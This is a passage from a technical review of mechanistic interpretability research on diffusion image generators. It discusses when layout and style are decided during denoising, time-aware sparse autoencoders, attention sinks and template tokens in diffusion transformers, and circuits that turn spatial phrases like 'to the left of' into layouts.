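In the early stage, the layout was already predictable but not yet fixed, since edits could still move objects where the experimenters wanted them. Editing style features at this stage rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, editing style features changed the style and left the objects in place, but attempts to move objects distorted the image or turned one object into another. For example, when the experimenters tried to move a large book to the top left, a teacup there turned into a book and the large book stayed where it was. In the final stage, neither kind of edit changed more than small details and textures.

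The 80% success rate is good evidence that the early layout can be changed. The drop to 35% is harder to interpret because the intervention strength was 4,000 in the early stage and 400 in the middle stage. Even the weaker intervention distorted pictures, so a stronger one might not have helped, but a comparison at equal LPIPS would be fairer.

The early failure of style edits is weaker evidence. Tinaz and colleagues selected the style features from the middle-stage dictionary, then used the features with the most similar labels in the other two dictionaries, so an early edit could also fail because the features were poorly matched. The criterion for success is also lenient, since an edit that moved CLIP similarity up or down at random would meet it about half the time.

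### Is style decided early or in the middle?

In another experiment, style seems to be decided much earlier. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt partway through a run rather than the activations, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". They varied the step at which the prompt changed, and a vision-language model judged whether the finished picture showed the new attribute. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1.

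Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added to the prompt early in the run. Age and gender could usually be added until around the middle, and accessories could be added latest. In SDXL, adding an accessory still worked half the time with about 41% of the run left. Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 generally became fixed earlier than those from the older models. Both use rectified flow, so they may have a different amount of noise left at the same point in the run, which could explain part of the difference.

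The two results for style are compatible because a new prompt can come too late to change the style while steering still affects it. Switching the prompt tests how long the network's normal response to text can still change the picture, but steering can push the activations harder than any prompt would. Tinaz and colleagues also count a slightly more cartoonish picture as a success, whereas Sammani and colleagues require their judge to recognise the new style.

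### Why one dictionary may not fit every step

Tinaz and colleagues' dictionary for a block in the U-Net's expanding half, with ten features active at each position, explained 58% of the variance at the first step, 45% in the middle and 44% at the end. Later activations are apparently harder to describe with so few features. The labels of different features also became more distinct, with their average similarity falling from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last. A dictionary that suits the early steps may therefore be too coarse for later ones.

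Training a separate dictionary for each step avoids this problem, but the features in different dictionaries are not directly comparable. To follow a feature through the run, researchers first have to work out which features correspond. Two newer methods try to keep a single dictionary and still account for time.

### TIDE: adjusting activations to the step

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use one dictionary for all the steps of a diffusion transformer, but rescale and shift the activations according to the timestep t:

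x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Suppose the same content produces an activation of 2 at an early step and 8 at a late one. Multiplying each activation by one plus a scale, with a scale of 3 at the early step and 0 at the late one and no shift, gives 8 both times, so one feature can describe the content at both steps. A small network computes the scale and shift, and its initial weights come from the part of the transformer that adjusts activations to the timestep.

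They trained a dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α on 80,000 captioned images, adding noise to the images to imitate different denoising steps. The time adjustment reduced the average reconstruction error across layers by 19% on new images, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity between real and reconstructed activations hardly changed (0.962 to 0.964).

Replacing real activations with reconstructions raised the FID from 7.30 to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE, but only to 7.45 with TIDE. At the second-to-last block, however, the ordinary SAE did better, with an FID of 7.34 compared with 7.64 for TIDE.

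The dictionary is also much less sparse than Surkov and colleagues'. It uses about 3,700 features to describe each token, or 5% of its 73,728, whereas Surkov and colleagues used at most 160. Using so many features makes accurate reconstruction easier, but the description is too long for a person to read in full. Huang and colleagues used the features to remove Rococo style, make a person look older and change a building's orientation. These edits show that the features can affect the picture, but not how reliably they do so.

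### Residualized temporal SAEs: recording what changes

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train one dictionary on whole runs. They recorded bottleneck activations at six points in 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of each activation carried over from the previous point, and a linear prediction from one point to the next explained 67% of the variance. A dictionary trained directly on the six activations would use many of its features to describe this carried-over content. They therefore keep the first activation and replace each later one with the part that the prediction misses:

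rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Suppose the activation is a single number that takes the values 10, 8 and 9.4, and each prediction is 0.8 times the previous value. The prediction for the second point is 8, which leaves a residual of 0. The prediction for the third is 6.4, which leaves a residual of 3. The SAE receives 10, 0 and 3, so it is clear that something new entered at the third point.

Each feature covers all six points. Reversing the subtraction turns a feature back into a series of activations that a researcher can add during generation. For 64% of the 3,840 features, at least three fifths of the measured change occurred at a single transition between points, compared with 4% when Yeung and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on ordinary activations.

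One experiment examined whether the features record when something happened by switching from one prompt to the other in each of 290 RIEBench pairs at step 9, 19, 29 or 39. The test was whether a simple classifier could identify the step of the switch from the change in the features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained in activations | Variance explained in residuals | Switch dated, all features (chance 25%) | Switch dated, five features |
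|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, residuals | 47% | 31% | 45% | 40% |
| Whole run, ordinary activations | 58% | 18% | 31% | 33% |
| Separate for each point, residuals | 44% | 33% | 63% | 42% |
| Shared by all points, ordinary activations | 53% | 20% | 35% | 32% |

The residual method describes changes better and the activations themselves worse, as its design implies. Separate dictionaries identified the time of the switch most accurately because each of their features belongs to one point in denoising, so which features are active shows the time. With only five features, they did about as well as the residual dictionary for whole runs. The advantage of that residual dictionary is that researchers can follow its features over time.

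Earlier switches cause larger changes, so a classifier could tell when a switch happened from the size of the change alone. When Yeung and colleagues removed the differences in size, accuracy rose to 54% for the residual dictionary and fell to 27% for the ordinary one. In the residual dictionary, the timing of a switch therefore affects which features change as well as how much they change.

In the same runs, the prompt lost influence as denoising progressed. A switch at step 9 changed the edited region by an LPIPS distance of at most 0.63 in 90% of cases. The corresponding maximum was 0.40 for a switch at step 19, 0.15 at step 29 and 0.04 at step 39. This decline fits the shift from text-driven to image-driven computation seen in attribution graphs, which trace a feature back to its causes.

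The residual method gave little measurable improvement in steering. Yeung and colleagues compared several dictionaries at equal LPIPS distances, and most differences in steering were too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the difference between two prompts' activations, without any dictionary, worked about as well.

They also compared their method with a TIDE-style dictionary on DiT-XL/2, one of Peebles and Xie's class-label transformers. Using five features, they correctly identified when the label changed 62% of the time with the residual dictionary and 54% with the TIDE-style one (chance was 33%). But the size of the change in the TIDE-style features alone was enough to date 90% of the label changes. After they removed this clue, the two dictionaries were equally accurate with five features, but the residual one led by 27 percentage points with all features.

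### Do one-step features still work?

Surkov and colleagues' features from one step of SDXL Turbo also worked in four-step runs and in SDXL, which seems to make time-aware dictionaries unnecessary. Yeung and colleagues' measurements suggest why the features transfer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck activations from roughly the first 10 to 15 steps resemble one another, while those from the remaining steps form a second group and differ mainly in scale. A feature's direction can stay useful when the scale changes, and TIDE's adjustment corrects for such changes.

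SDXL Turbo may also be a favourable case. It produces layout, style and detail in a single step, so its one-step dictionary can contain features for all three. The first step of an ordinary 50-step model may have little detail to represent.

Yeung and colleagues also trained a dictionary on only the first step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it to steer all the others. At an LPIPS distance of 0.25, it raised CLIP similarity by 0.25, compared with 0.34 for their own method. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely (0.08 to 0.41 and 0.20 to 0.49), so the experiment does not establish that steering needs a time-aware dictionary. The residual method's advantage over a dictionary shared by all steps is clearer for finding when a change happens.

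### Global and local content in a diffusion transformer

In the theory of *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026), two linked diffusion processes settle their shared global structure before they settle their differences. The paper calls the interval a synchronization gap and tests the idea on a small model of handwritten digits. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, looked for a related gap between global and local content in DiT-XL/2. They made two pictures at once and let each run attend to the other:

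output = (attention within the run + g · attention to the other run) / (1 + g)

To find when content becomes fixed, one experiment linked two runs for part of a 100-step denoising process, then separated them and compared the finished pictures. The parameter g sets how strongly the runs are linked. With g = 0 they are independent, and with g = 1 both sources have equal weight. The experiment measured coarse structure by averaging over large areas, and fine detail by what this averaging removes. The longer the runs stayed linked, the more similar the pictures became.

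At medium and strong values of g, agreement between runs on coarse structure reached the midpoint of its rise about 39 to 41 steps before agreement on fine detail did. However, the sampler added independent noise to each run after the runs separated. Late in a run, this noise is weak and mainly affects fine detail, so the noise alone could cause some of the gap.

In a second experiment, without added noise, Albrychiewicz and colleagues recorded the difference between the two runs' activations in each of the 28 layers. They separated it into leading directions, along which the runs differed most at the start, and trailing directions, along which they differed less. At step 53 of unlinked runs, the leading and trailing differences had changed by similar factors in most layers. In about the last five layers, the trailing differences remained clearly larger than the leading ones relative to their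 starting sizes. Between roughly layers 16 and 22, the leading differences were larger by this measure, but the results varied widely between random seeds.

They interpret this to mean that global content becomes fixed before local content, and that the distinction emerges in the last layers. But the leading and trailing directions are statistical, and the paper distinguishes them from coarse and fine structure in the picture. The experiment doesn't intervene on the last five layers separately, so it shows where the difference appears but not which layers cause it.

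The theory predicts that the gap shrinks with the factor (1 − g)/(1 + g). At g = 0.3 this factor is still 0.54, yet the gap inside the network has almost disappeared. The theory therefore correctly predicts that the gap shrinks but does not explain how quickly.

### Does the order come from the network or the noise?

The usual noise hides fine detail before it hides coarse structure. Natural images vary much more in their broad areas of light and colour than in their fine detail, while the added noise is equally strong at every scale. For a component with variance C, the signal-to-noise ratio is

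ᾱₜ · C / (1 − ᾱₜ)

In an invented example, C is 100 for a coarse component and 1 for a fine one. At ᾱₜ = 0.01, the coarse component has about the same variance as the noise, while the fine one has about 1/100 of the noise's variance. At ᾱₜ = 0.5, the fine component's variance equals the noise's, and the coarse component's is 100 times larger. Any network that removes this noise will therefore have usable information about coarse structure first.

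Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested whether the coarse-to-fine order persists when coarse and fine components have the same signal-to-noise ratio at every step. They trained standard U-Nets with noise proportional to the images' variance at each scale. The order disappeared, and the models generated all scales together.

Image quality remained comparable on most of the datasets. With 1,000 steps, the better of two equal-noise versions had an FID (lower is better) of 13.63 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, against 13.85 for the better standard version. The scores for churches were 19.80 and 20.09. The equal-noise version did worse on faces, with 8.56 against 6.59. Good images therefore don't generally require the coarse-to-fine order, and a U-Net doesn't impose that order by itself.

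This casts doubt on Albrychiewicz and colleagues' description of the synchronization gap as an intrinsic property of the architecture. They found a gap in unlinked runs, so the link can't be its only cause. But their network was trained with ordinary noise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training with that noise. Comparing diffusion transformers trained with ordinary noise and with equal noise would separate them.

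Falck and colleagues' models were small and took no prompts, and the scales they measured are not the same as layout and style. A cartoon look, for instance, involves both broad areas of flat colour and sharp outlines. Sammani and colleagues found that in SDXL they could add a baby later in denoising to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, but could add a teenager later to the bus stop than to the playground. The noise schedule was the same for both scenes, so the difference must come from what the network learned about which people belong where.

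Researchers could separate the two causes for layout and style by training a text-to-image model with equal noise at all scales, then repeating the experiments that moved objects, steered style and switched prompts. If layout still became fixed before style, the usual difference in noise between coarse and fine structure could not be the reason for that order.

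## How does the prompt reach the image in a diffusion transformer?

In a U-Net, the prompt reaches the image through cross-attention layers, so an experimenter can test what a word does by changing the input to those layers. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and many newer models have no such layers. They process text and image tokens in the same attention operation, where the two kinds of token change each other. A word can therefore affect the image through other tokens, including some that do not represent any word.

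### One attention operation for text and image

At its standard image size, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). Each block joins them into one sequence, runs joint attention over it, and splits it back into image and text streams. Joint attention moves information from text to image, from image to text, among image tokens, and among text tokens.

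| | From text tokens | From image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| To text tokens | the rest of the prompt | the current state of the picture |
| To image tokens | the prompt | other parts of the picture |

The flow of information from image to text, which a U-Net lacks, makes a word's influence on the image hard to trace. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a wooden table". In one block, the cube's patches attend to "red". In the next, the token for "table" attends to those patches and receives some of that colour information. In the block after that, a patch elsewhere attends to "table" and receives it too. An attention map for "red" would not show this indirect route. Colour can also spread from patch to patch in a U-Net, but the token for "table" does not change after the text encoder produces it.

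In joint attention, each image token also divides its attention between the prompt and the image, so it can attend almost entirely to other image tokens. If it spread its attention evenly over all 4,429 tokens, the 333 prompt tokens would get 7.5%. In a cross-attention layer, by contrast, the weights that an image position gives to the prompt always add up to 1.

### How text tokens change along the way

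Training compares only the image tokens with a target. Text tokens matter only through their effect on the image, so the token for "red" need not keep representing "red". *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) used small classifiers to predict from a text token's activation whether it came from a noun, an adjective, a numeral, a spatial relation or something else. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1[dev], the classifiers' accuracy fell with depth, most steeply for spatial relations.

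The paper calls this "prompt forgetting", but the classifiers tested only whether a word's category can still be read from its own token. By then, the image tokens may have taken over what the model needs. The later blocks do still use the text tokens, however. Adding a small multiple of the early text activations back into the later blocks raised the GenEval score from 0.718 to 0.764 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 0.661 to 0.699 in FLUX.1[dev]. (GenEval checks automatically whether pictures contain the objects, colours, numbers and positions named in 553 prompts.)

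Text tokens can also gain information inside the denoising network. Image generators fill up short prompts with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that FLUX.1's text encoder puts almost nothing about the prompt into them. In another experiment, the image tokens had access to the padding tokens from a normal run, but every word's token came from an empty prompt. The resulting images had an average CLIP score with the prompt of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for normal images and 0.10 for an entirely empty prompt. The padding must therefore have picked up information in the denoising network. This information seems to concern appearance more than content. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a cosy image that otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

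### ConceptAttention

These changes complicate attention maps. Mapping "sky" in a picture whose prompt does not mention it would require adding the word to the prompt, which would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding tokens that receive information from the picture but do not send any back.

The method encodes each chosen word separately and passes it through FLUX.1's two-stream blocks, using the weights that the model applies to text. These concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another. The image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same. In each block, attention produces an output vector oₓ for every image token and o_c for every concept. The map is

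softmax(oₓ · o_c)

where the softmax runs over the concepts. If a patch scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for both "sky" and "grass", then "cat" gets 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each. The final map is an average over several blocks.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through FLUX.1[schnell] and compared the maps with the outlines. The table gives the average overlap.

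| Method | ImageNet, one object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention in FLUX.1 | 71.0% | 76.5% | 51.4% |
| Attention weights in FLUX.1 | 59.9% | 54.8% | 27.0% |
| Tang and colleagues' attention maps in SDXL | 64.6% | 56.0% | 11.0% |

The improvement over FLUX.1's attention weights comes from comparing the attention outputs at each token instead of how strongly the tokens attend to each other. Letting the concepts attend to one another also helps. Without this, the overlap on ImageNet fell from 71.0% to 62.0%. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between concepts keeps them distinct.

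The test was easier than finding unknown objects because the method received the objects' names, along with background words such as "grass". The maps also cannot show what caused the picture, since the concept tokens do not influence it. A sharp map for "dragon" means that the patches it highlights contain information matching "dragon". That information may have come from the prompt's token for "dragon", another text token or neighbouring patches.

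### Template tokens

Some newer models encode the prompt with a chat language model, placing the user's words inside a fixed template. In Qwen-Image, an open-weight MM-DiT from Alibaba, the denoising network receives the prompt followed by five template tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the next one, the word "assistant" and two line breaks. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tokens help maintain what the picture shows.

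They first split the image tokens' attention to text between the prompt and the template. For the prompt "An apple", the template received 23% of the image tokens' total attention and the two prompt tokens received 2%. Across the GenEval prompts, which average about eight tokens, 76% of the attention to text went to the template. For prompts averaging 82 tokens, this share fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token. The template also received most of the attention to text in two other models, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

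The template tokens contain little about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and the median similarity between the new and original pictures was 0.99. A few pictures lost their object or showed the wrong number of objects, but guidance corrected most of these errors.

To find out where the template tokens get information later, the researchers prevented them from attending to either the prompt tokens or the image tokens, first in the first block alone, then in the first two, and so on. They used a distilled version of Qwen-Image and ran it for a single denoising step. The model still drew an apple when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. When they couldn't attend to the image, restricting only the first block had little effect, but the apple disappeared once the restriction covered the first two.

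The image tokens enter the first block as pure noise, so they contain no information about an apple yet. Li and colleagues conclude that meaning passes from the prompt into the image tokens in the first block, and from the image tokens into the template tokens in the second. It can then pass back from the template tokens to the image tokens in later blocks.

The experiment shows that the template tokens need access to the image, but it is weaker evidence that they get the apple's identity from it. Without the image tokens, their attention must all go to a few text tokens, which could produce out-of-distribution activations and spoil any picture. Blocking an equal amount of attention to something else would test this.

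In another experiment, Li and colleagues ran the model once for an apple and once for a banana, then copied the queries, keys and values of only the template tokens, or only the prompt tokens, from the banana run into the apple run. Copying those of the template tokens in a fraction of the blocks changed the picture drastically, while copying those of the prompt tokens changed little until it covered nearly all the blocks. Neither intervention produced a banana. The picture drifted instead towards the portrait of a person that this model draws without a prompt. The template tokens therefore seem necessary for keeping the apple but not sufficient for making a banana. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity.

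### Which heads carry the object?

The apple did become a banana when they copied whole attention heads, including the queries, keys and values of the image tokens. Copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough when they started with those that attend least to the prompt. When they started with those that attend most to it, the image again drifted towards the default portrait. The heads that attend most to the prompt are therefore largely separate from those that carry the object. This doesn't show that the template tokens carry the object, because heads that attend little to the prompt may attend mainly to the image.

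The roughly 270 heads that were most effective at changing the object were concentrated at the two ends of the network, with 89 in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten and 96 in the forty between. Copying only the early heads changed the apple cleanly. Copying only the middle heads had almost no effect, and copying only the late heads changed the object but distorted it. Li and colleagues infer that early blocks determine which object appears, middle blocks pass that information on and late blocks refine the object.

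They then used these findings to reduce computation by removing the 360 heads that attend most to the prompt, a quarter of the total, during the last 80% of the denoising steps. This saves 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the computation in joint attention. The GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 74.7. The images changed more than one would expect from this small drop. Their average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.39, and their score from a model trained to predict human preferences fell from 9.56 to 8.76.

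A comparison with 288 removed heads shows how much the choice matters.

| Heads removed | GenEval | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Most attention to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Li and colleagues point out that removing the template-reading heads does more damage than removing the prompt-reading ones. But removing random heads does far more damage than either, so heads that attend strongly to the template are less important than average in these steps. The random selection probably includes many heads that connect parts of the image, and silencing even a small fraction of those turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches.

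Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call the prompt-reading heads "causally inert". They left all heads unchanged during the first 20% of the steps because the model determines the object then, but those heads may bring the prompt into the image during the same steps. Copying those heads from the banana run also disturbed the apple, so they have some effect.

### Attention sinks

The template tokens are attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is useful to it. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

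*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention sinks in two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1[dev] and Z-Image, and an autoregressive model, Infinity-2B. In the diffusion transformers, sinks tend to lie among the text tokens, at the boundary between text and image, or in a corner of the picture. Infinity-2B predicts a picture at successively finer scales, starting with a single token for the whole canvas, and that token is its main sink.

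Li, Yang and colleagues intervened on the 50 heads in each model whose attention is most concentrated on a single token. The logit penalty subtracts 10 from the sinks' attention scores before the softmax, which cuts their weight relative to other tokens about 22,000-fold. Value zeroing keeps the attention weights but sets the sinks' value vectors to zero. Head pruning removes the heads' entire output. The table gives the average change over four scores, two for how well the images follow the prompt and two for predicted human preference.

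| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Value zeroing | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Head pruning | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In the diffusion models, redirecting attention away from the sinks with a logit penalty caused almost no loss. Zeroing the sinks' values did slightly more harm, which suggests that those values contain something useful. Zeroing also leaves the heads attending to an empty token, whereas the logit penalty shifts their attention to other tokens.

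Head pruning has the largest effect, but it also removes any functions of the heads that are unrelated to sinks. In Z-Image, removing 50 random heads lowered the scores by 1.84% on average, and removing the 50 heads with the least concentrated attention lowered them by 1.60%. Most of the 2.36% loss therefore seems to come from removing 50 heads of any kind.

The effect of removing the sink tokens themselves varied greatly between models. In FLUX.1, removing three common sinks throughout the run reduced the GenEval score from 67.1 to 64.8. In Infinity-2B, removing the first token from the second scale onwards reduced the score from 64.6 to 11.4. This token holds the model's only coarse version of the whole picture at that point, so the model would need it even if it attracted little attention. Because many sinks occupy special positions in the layout, Li, Yang and colleagues interpret their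 results as "pathway sensitivity rather than isolated causal effects".

They also trained an extra token with no content for FLUX.1, to see whether it would replace the existing sinks. The GenEval score rose to 68.9, but the new token was the strongest sink in only 0.53% of cases, and the old sinks remained almost as common as before. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that moving sinks helps.

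### Is strong attention a sign of importance?

Whether a heavily attended token is important depends on what it is supposed to affect. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the token that attracted the most attention, called the sink, in each head of a middle block of Stable Diffusion 3 at every step. The sink received about 9.5% of the attention on average, and over 99.9% of the sinks they classified were text tokens. Blocking the sink made no measurable difference to how well images matched their prompts or to predicted preference.

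Yet the pictures changed. In a stricter version, in which all heads in the block lost the same token, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.35, compared with 0.05 when a random token was blocked. The sink therefore influences which picture the model makes, even though the new picture fits the prompt equally well. When Wu and Summa blocked 50 tokens, predicted preference also fell more than it did with random tokens, while the CLIP score remained stable.

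This need not contradict the evidence that template tokens maintain an apple in Qwen-Image. Wu and Summa intervened in at most three blocks, so other blocks could have compensated. The Qwen-Image experiments changed the template tokens across many consecutive blocks. Stable Diffusion 3 also has no chat template.

Attention weights are still a poor measure of a token's importance in these models. As in a U-Net, they leave out the value vectors. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that in certain blocks of Stable Diffusion 3, especially the ninth, value vectors are much larger for text tokens than for image tokens, so the same weight can transfer much more from a text token. The weights also do not show what a text token represents by the time an image token attends to it, or whether another token could supply the same information.

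They are useful for choosing which tokens to test. Wu and Summa's comparison with random tokens shows whether a chosen token has more effect than a random one. The experiments that copied or restricted Qwen-Image's template tokens lack this control, so disturbing any five text tokens in many blocks might cause some of the same damage to the apple.

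## How does a network turn “to the left of” into a layout?

Unlike "red" or "cube", "to the left of" has no appearance of its own, so the network has to turn the phrase into positions for two objects. The generators that researchers can download do this badly. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on spatial prompts. On the simplest prompts, which describe where one object is relative to another from the viewer's perspective, GPT-Image-2 succeeded 75.1% of the time, FLUX.1[dev] 15.2% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 8.4%. A picture also failed if an object faced the wrong way, so the models probably got the placement right more often than these scores suggest. Still, it is hard to find the mechanism for a task in a model that rarely succeeds at it, so some researchers have trained small models on this one task and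 analyzed those instead.

### A model that draws two shapes

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 small pictures. Each picture shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The shapes are circles, triangles and squares. Most captions state one of eight spatial relations (the four sides and the four diagonals). Their wording varies somewhat, and they often leave out the colours.

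The models follow the design of PixArt, so the prompt reaches the 64 image tokens only through cross-attention. The largest model has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each. Wang and colleagues kept this design and varied the text encoder. Some models use T5, in which the vector for each word includes information from the whole sentence. Others give each token a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the prompt, so the vector for "square" contains nothing about "left". They also tried CLIP and random vectors without the position code.

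The table gives results for the largest model, on the wording used in training.

| Text encoder | Both shapes present | Colours on the right shapes | Relation also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position | 87.7% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| T5 | 85.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| CLIP | 80.6% | 77.2% | 75.9% |
| Random vectors without position | 85.9% | 41.5% | 20.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the accuracy as "near-perfect", which is too strong for 84% and 81%. Almost all the failures are in drawing the objects, though. When the first three models drew the right two objects, they arranged them correctly over 98% of the time. Without the position code, accuracy halves at each stage because the model receives the same set of words for "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square". It has to guess which shape is red and which goes on top.

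### How to search ten million attention maps

Even a model this small produces a separate map for every head, denoising step and word, both with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues searched over 10 million maps with a method they call attention synopsis:

1. Generate 49 pictures for a prompt in 14 steps each, and record all the cross-attention maps.
2. Outline the shapes in the finished pictures, and use the outlines to sort the image tokens into square, triangle, circle and background.
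3. Sort the text tokens into groups, such as shape words and relation words.
4. For each head, add up the attention from one group of image tokens to one group of words, then average over the steps.

This gives one number per head for each pairing, such as the attention from the triangle's tokens to "upper left". The outlines come from the finished picture, so the method can detect a head attending from the triangle's future position while the picture is still noise.

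A second method needs no pictures at all. It takes the fixed vector p that encodes a position in the image and the vector r for a relation, and computes the attention score between them directly from a head's query and key matrices:

score = (W_Q p) · (W_K r)

Doing this for every position gives an 8 × 8 map, which Wang and colleagues compare with an ideal slope. If x runs from −1 at the left to 1 at the right, and y from −1 at the top to 1 at the bottom, the slope for "upper left" is −(x + y)/√2. It is 1.41 in the top left corner, 0 in the middle and −1.41 in the bottom right corner. A head whose maps match the slopes for all eight relations is a good candidate. The calculation assumes that position dominates the query. It identifies heads that could turn a relation into a layout, but an ablation is still needed to test whether the model relies on them.

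### With random embeddings: mark the place, then draw the shape

Suppose the prompt is "blue triangle is to the upper left of red square", and the model uses random embeddings with position codes. One head, L2H8 (layer 2, head 8), accounts for most of the attention to relation words for the first object. Its attention scores for "upper left" are highest in the top left corner and fall towards the bottom right. These scores depend mainly on position, so the head works from the first denoising step. It writes more into the residual stream where its attention is stronger, leaving a tag that marks where the first object should go.

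Another head, L4H3, matches shapes to positions. Image tokens with the tag attend to "triangle", and the head writes information about that shape into them, while tokens at the square's position attend to "square". L4H3 is most active at steps 4 to 8, well after L2H8 has tagged the image tokens.

The phrase "upper left" therefore specifies a region of the canvas rather than a position relative to the other object. This is enough for two objects, because a triangle near the top left of the canvas will usually be to the upper left of the square. Prompts with three or more objects would be a harder test.

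To check that L4H3 reads the tag, Wang and colleagues gave it an artificial input made of position codes and the output of L2H8. The tagged positions attended to the first object's shape word, while attention showed no clear pattern without the tag.

They then ablated single heads. Removing L2H8's attention to relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% (a lower baseline than in the full evaluation) to 33%, while doing the same to other heads had negligible effects. An accuracy of 33% is little better than chance, because two shapes placed at random would meet the criteria for the eight relations roughly 30% of the time. For "above", for example, the test only requires the first shape to be more than 8 pixels higher.

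Removing L4H3's attention to shape words had a smaller effect, reducing shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, so other heads must also supply information about shape. Relation heads appeared in three model sizes but not in the smallest, which got only 9% of relations right.

### With T5: the relation is inside another word

The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model, so Wang and colleagues hid one text token at a time from the image tokens. Hiding the relation words made little difference. Hiding the second shape word, "square" in the example, lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%, and hiding the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%.

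This suggests that T5 has already merged "upper left" into the vector for "square", but hiding "square" also removes the square from the picture. Without a square, the picture can't pass the relation test, even if the relation is stored elsewhere.

A better experiment edits the vector. Wang and colleagues modelled the vector for the second shape word as a sum of four parts:

V = V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

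They estimated the parts by regression over many prompts. The relation accounts for about 12% of the variance in T5's output. A small trained network then processes the text before it enters the transformer's attention layers. After this step, the relation accounts for 21% of the variance, while the share of the word's own shape falls from 37.5% to 15%. The model has apparently learned to amplify the relation during training.

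For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" part. The circle moved to the lower right of the square, and both objects kept their shapes and colours. They did not change the words "lower left", so the vector for "square" can control the layout. Because they tripled the part they added, the test doesn't show how much the relation affects the layout at its normal strength.

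From there, the process resembles the one in the random-embedding model. When Wang and colleagues used the extracted relation parts in their weight calculation, they found a head, L3H7, that turns those parts into slopes across the canvas. The main difference is which word the head reads. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports similar attention gradients in small models that match images with captions, so slopes may be a natural way for a transformer to represent left and right.

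### What a stray "the" does

Both models had learned from captions without "the", and Wang and colleagues tested them on prompts that include it. The table gives relation accuracy, where A and B are the two objects.

| Wording | Random vectors with position | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is left of B (as in training) | 84.3% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| A is left of the B | 86.2% | 49.8% | 78.2% |
| A left of the B | 84.2% | 40.0% | 76.8% |
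| the A is left of the B | 83.3% | 52.9% | 79.4% |

The T5 model still drew the right objects. With the wording that gave the worst layouts, it put the right colours on the right shapes 92.5% of the time, up from 82.0%. Only the arrangement went wrong, and in a consistent direction. When "the" was added before the second object in the prompt, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in a picture 128 pixels wide. The prompts covered all eight relations equally, so the average should have been close to zero.

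Wang and colleagues attribute this to T5's merged vector for "square". The extra word changes that vector, partly along the directions the model uses to identify relations. Reversing the order of the sentence or replacing a colour word with a synonym also damaged the T5 model's layouts.

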